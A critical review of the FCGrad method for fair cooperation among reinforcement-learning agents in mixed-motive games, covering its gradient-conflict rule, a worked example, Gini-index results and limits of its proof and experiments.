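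### Resolving conflicts between gradients

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) introduces FCGrad, a method that adjusts the direction in which each agent learns and leaves the rewards and the welfare function unchanged. Each agent estimates two gradients. One is the direction of change in its network that would most raise its own return ($g_{\text{ind}}$), and the other is the direction that would most raise the group's average return ($g_{\text{col}}$). If the two roughly agree, the agent follows the mixture $(1-\beta)g_{\text{ind}}+\beta g_{\text{col}}$.

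If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the agent's position decides. An agent below the group's average follows its own gradient, minus the part that would harm the group:

$$g_{\text{ind}}-c\,g_{\text{col}},\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{g_{\text{col}}\cdot g_{\text{ind}}}{g_{\text{col}}\cdot g_{\text{col}}}.$$

An agent above the average follows the group's gradient, minus the part that would harm itself.

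For example, a network with two parameters might have $g_{\text{ind}}=(1,0)$ and $g_{\text{col}}=(-1,1)$. An agent that is behind moves in the direction $(0.5,0.5)$, and a small step that way raises its own return and leaves the group's average unchanged. An agent that is ahead moves in the direction $(0,1)$, and a small step that way raises the average and leaves its own return unchanged.

Kim and Sycara prove that if the steps are small enough, neither the agent's return nor the average falls. If conflicts keep recurring, the gap between the two also shrinks to zero. They infer that all agents' returns improve together, but the proof covers only one agent's update. An update that raises one agent's return and leaves the average unchanged must lower another agent's return.

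The experiments compare FCGrad with other methods in three games, with four training runs per method. The table gives the Gini index for some of these methods. The fixed mixture always follows $(1-\beta)g_{\text{ind}}+\beta g_{\text{col}}$, even when the individual and collective gradients conflict.

| Agents | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the group's average | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
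| Selfish | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Kim and Sycara show the totals only as plots. In Cleanup, with four agents, FCGrad's total was comparable to that of agents trained on the group's average, and its worst-off agent did better than any other method's. In Harvest, FCGrad had both the highest total and the highest minimum. Inequity-averse agents had a slightly lower Gini index there, but they collected little. In Cleanup they failed to learn effectively, contrary to what Hughes and colleagues found. Kim and Sycara's printed formula for these agents, like Jiang and Lu's, omits the fading totals of past rewards.

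The captions don't explain the shaded bands, though a checklist attached to the paper mentions the mean and variance of the returns. With four runs per method, a statistical test would miss a difference of one standard deviation about four times in five. The "comparable" totals in Cleanup therefore don't rule out a large loss or gain.

Unfair Coins is different because its rules force the agents to lower their total to make their returns equal. It is a version of Coins, the two-agent game that Demir and colleagues used, but 15 of every 16 coins are green. Any coin earns 1, and taking one of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's return by 2. If each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 from 16 coins and the red agent earns 1. For equal returns, the red agent has to take 3.5 green coins on average, which leaves each agent with 4.5 and lowers the total from 16 to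 9. No equal division of 16 coins has a higher total, so full equality lowers the total by at least 44% however well the agents learn. FCGrad's agents ended with nearly identical returns and the highest minimum of any method. Unless sharing let them collect coins faster, their total must have been far below the maximum.

(The selfish agents' index of 0.509 in this game is above 0.5, the maximum for two agents with non-negative outcomes, so at least one agent must have had a negative return.)

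The fixed mixture has no fairness term. In Cleanup, where $\beta$ was 0.7, each agent counts another's apple as 37% of one of its own. The mixture accounts for most of the improvement in equality over agents trained on the group's average, lowering the Gini index from 0.558 to 0.266. The rule for conflicts lowered it further, to 0.223. These results fit the finding by Xu and colleagues that agents learned best when they gave their own returns extra weight.

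In Harvest, the rule for conflicts contributed more than the mixture did. The comparison may favour FCGrad slightly, because Kim and Sycara used the same $\beta$ for the fixed mixture as for FCGrad but report testing other values only for FCGrad.
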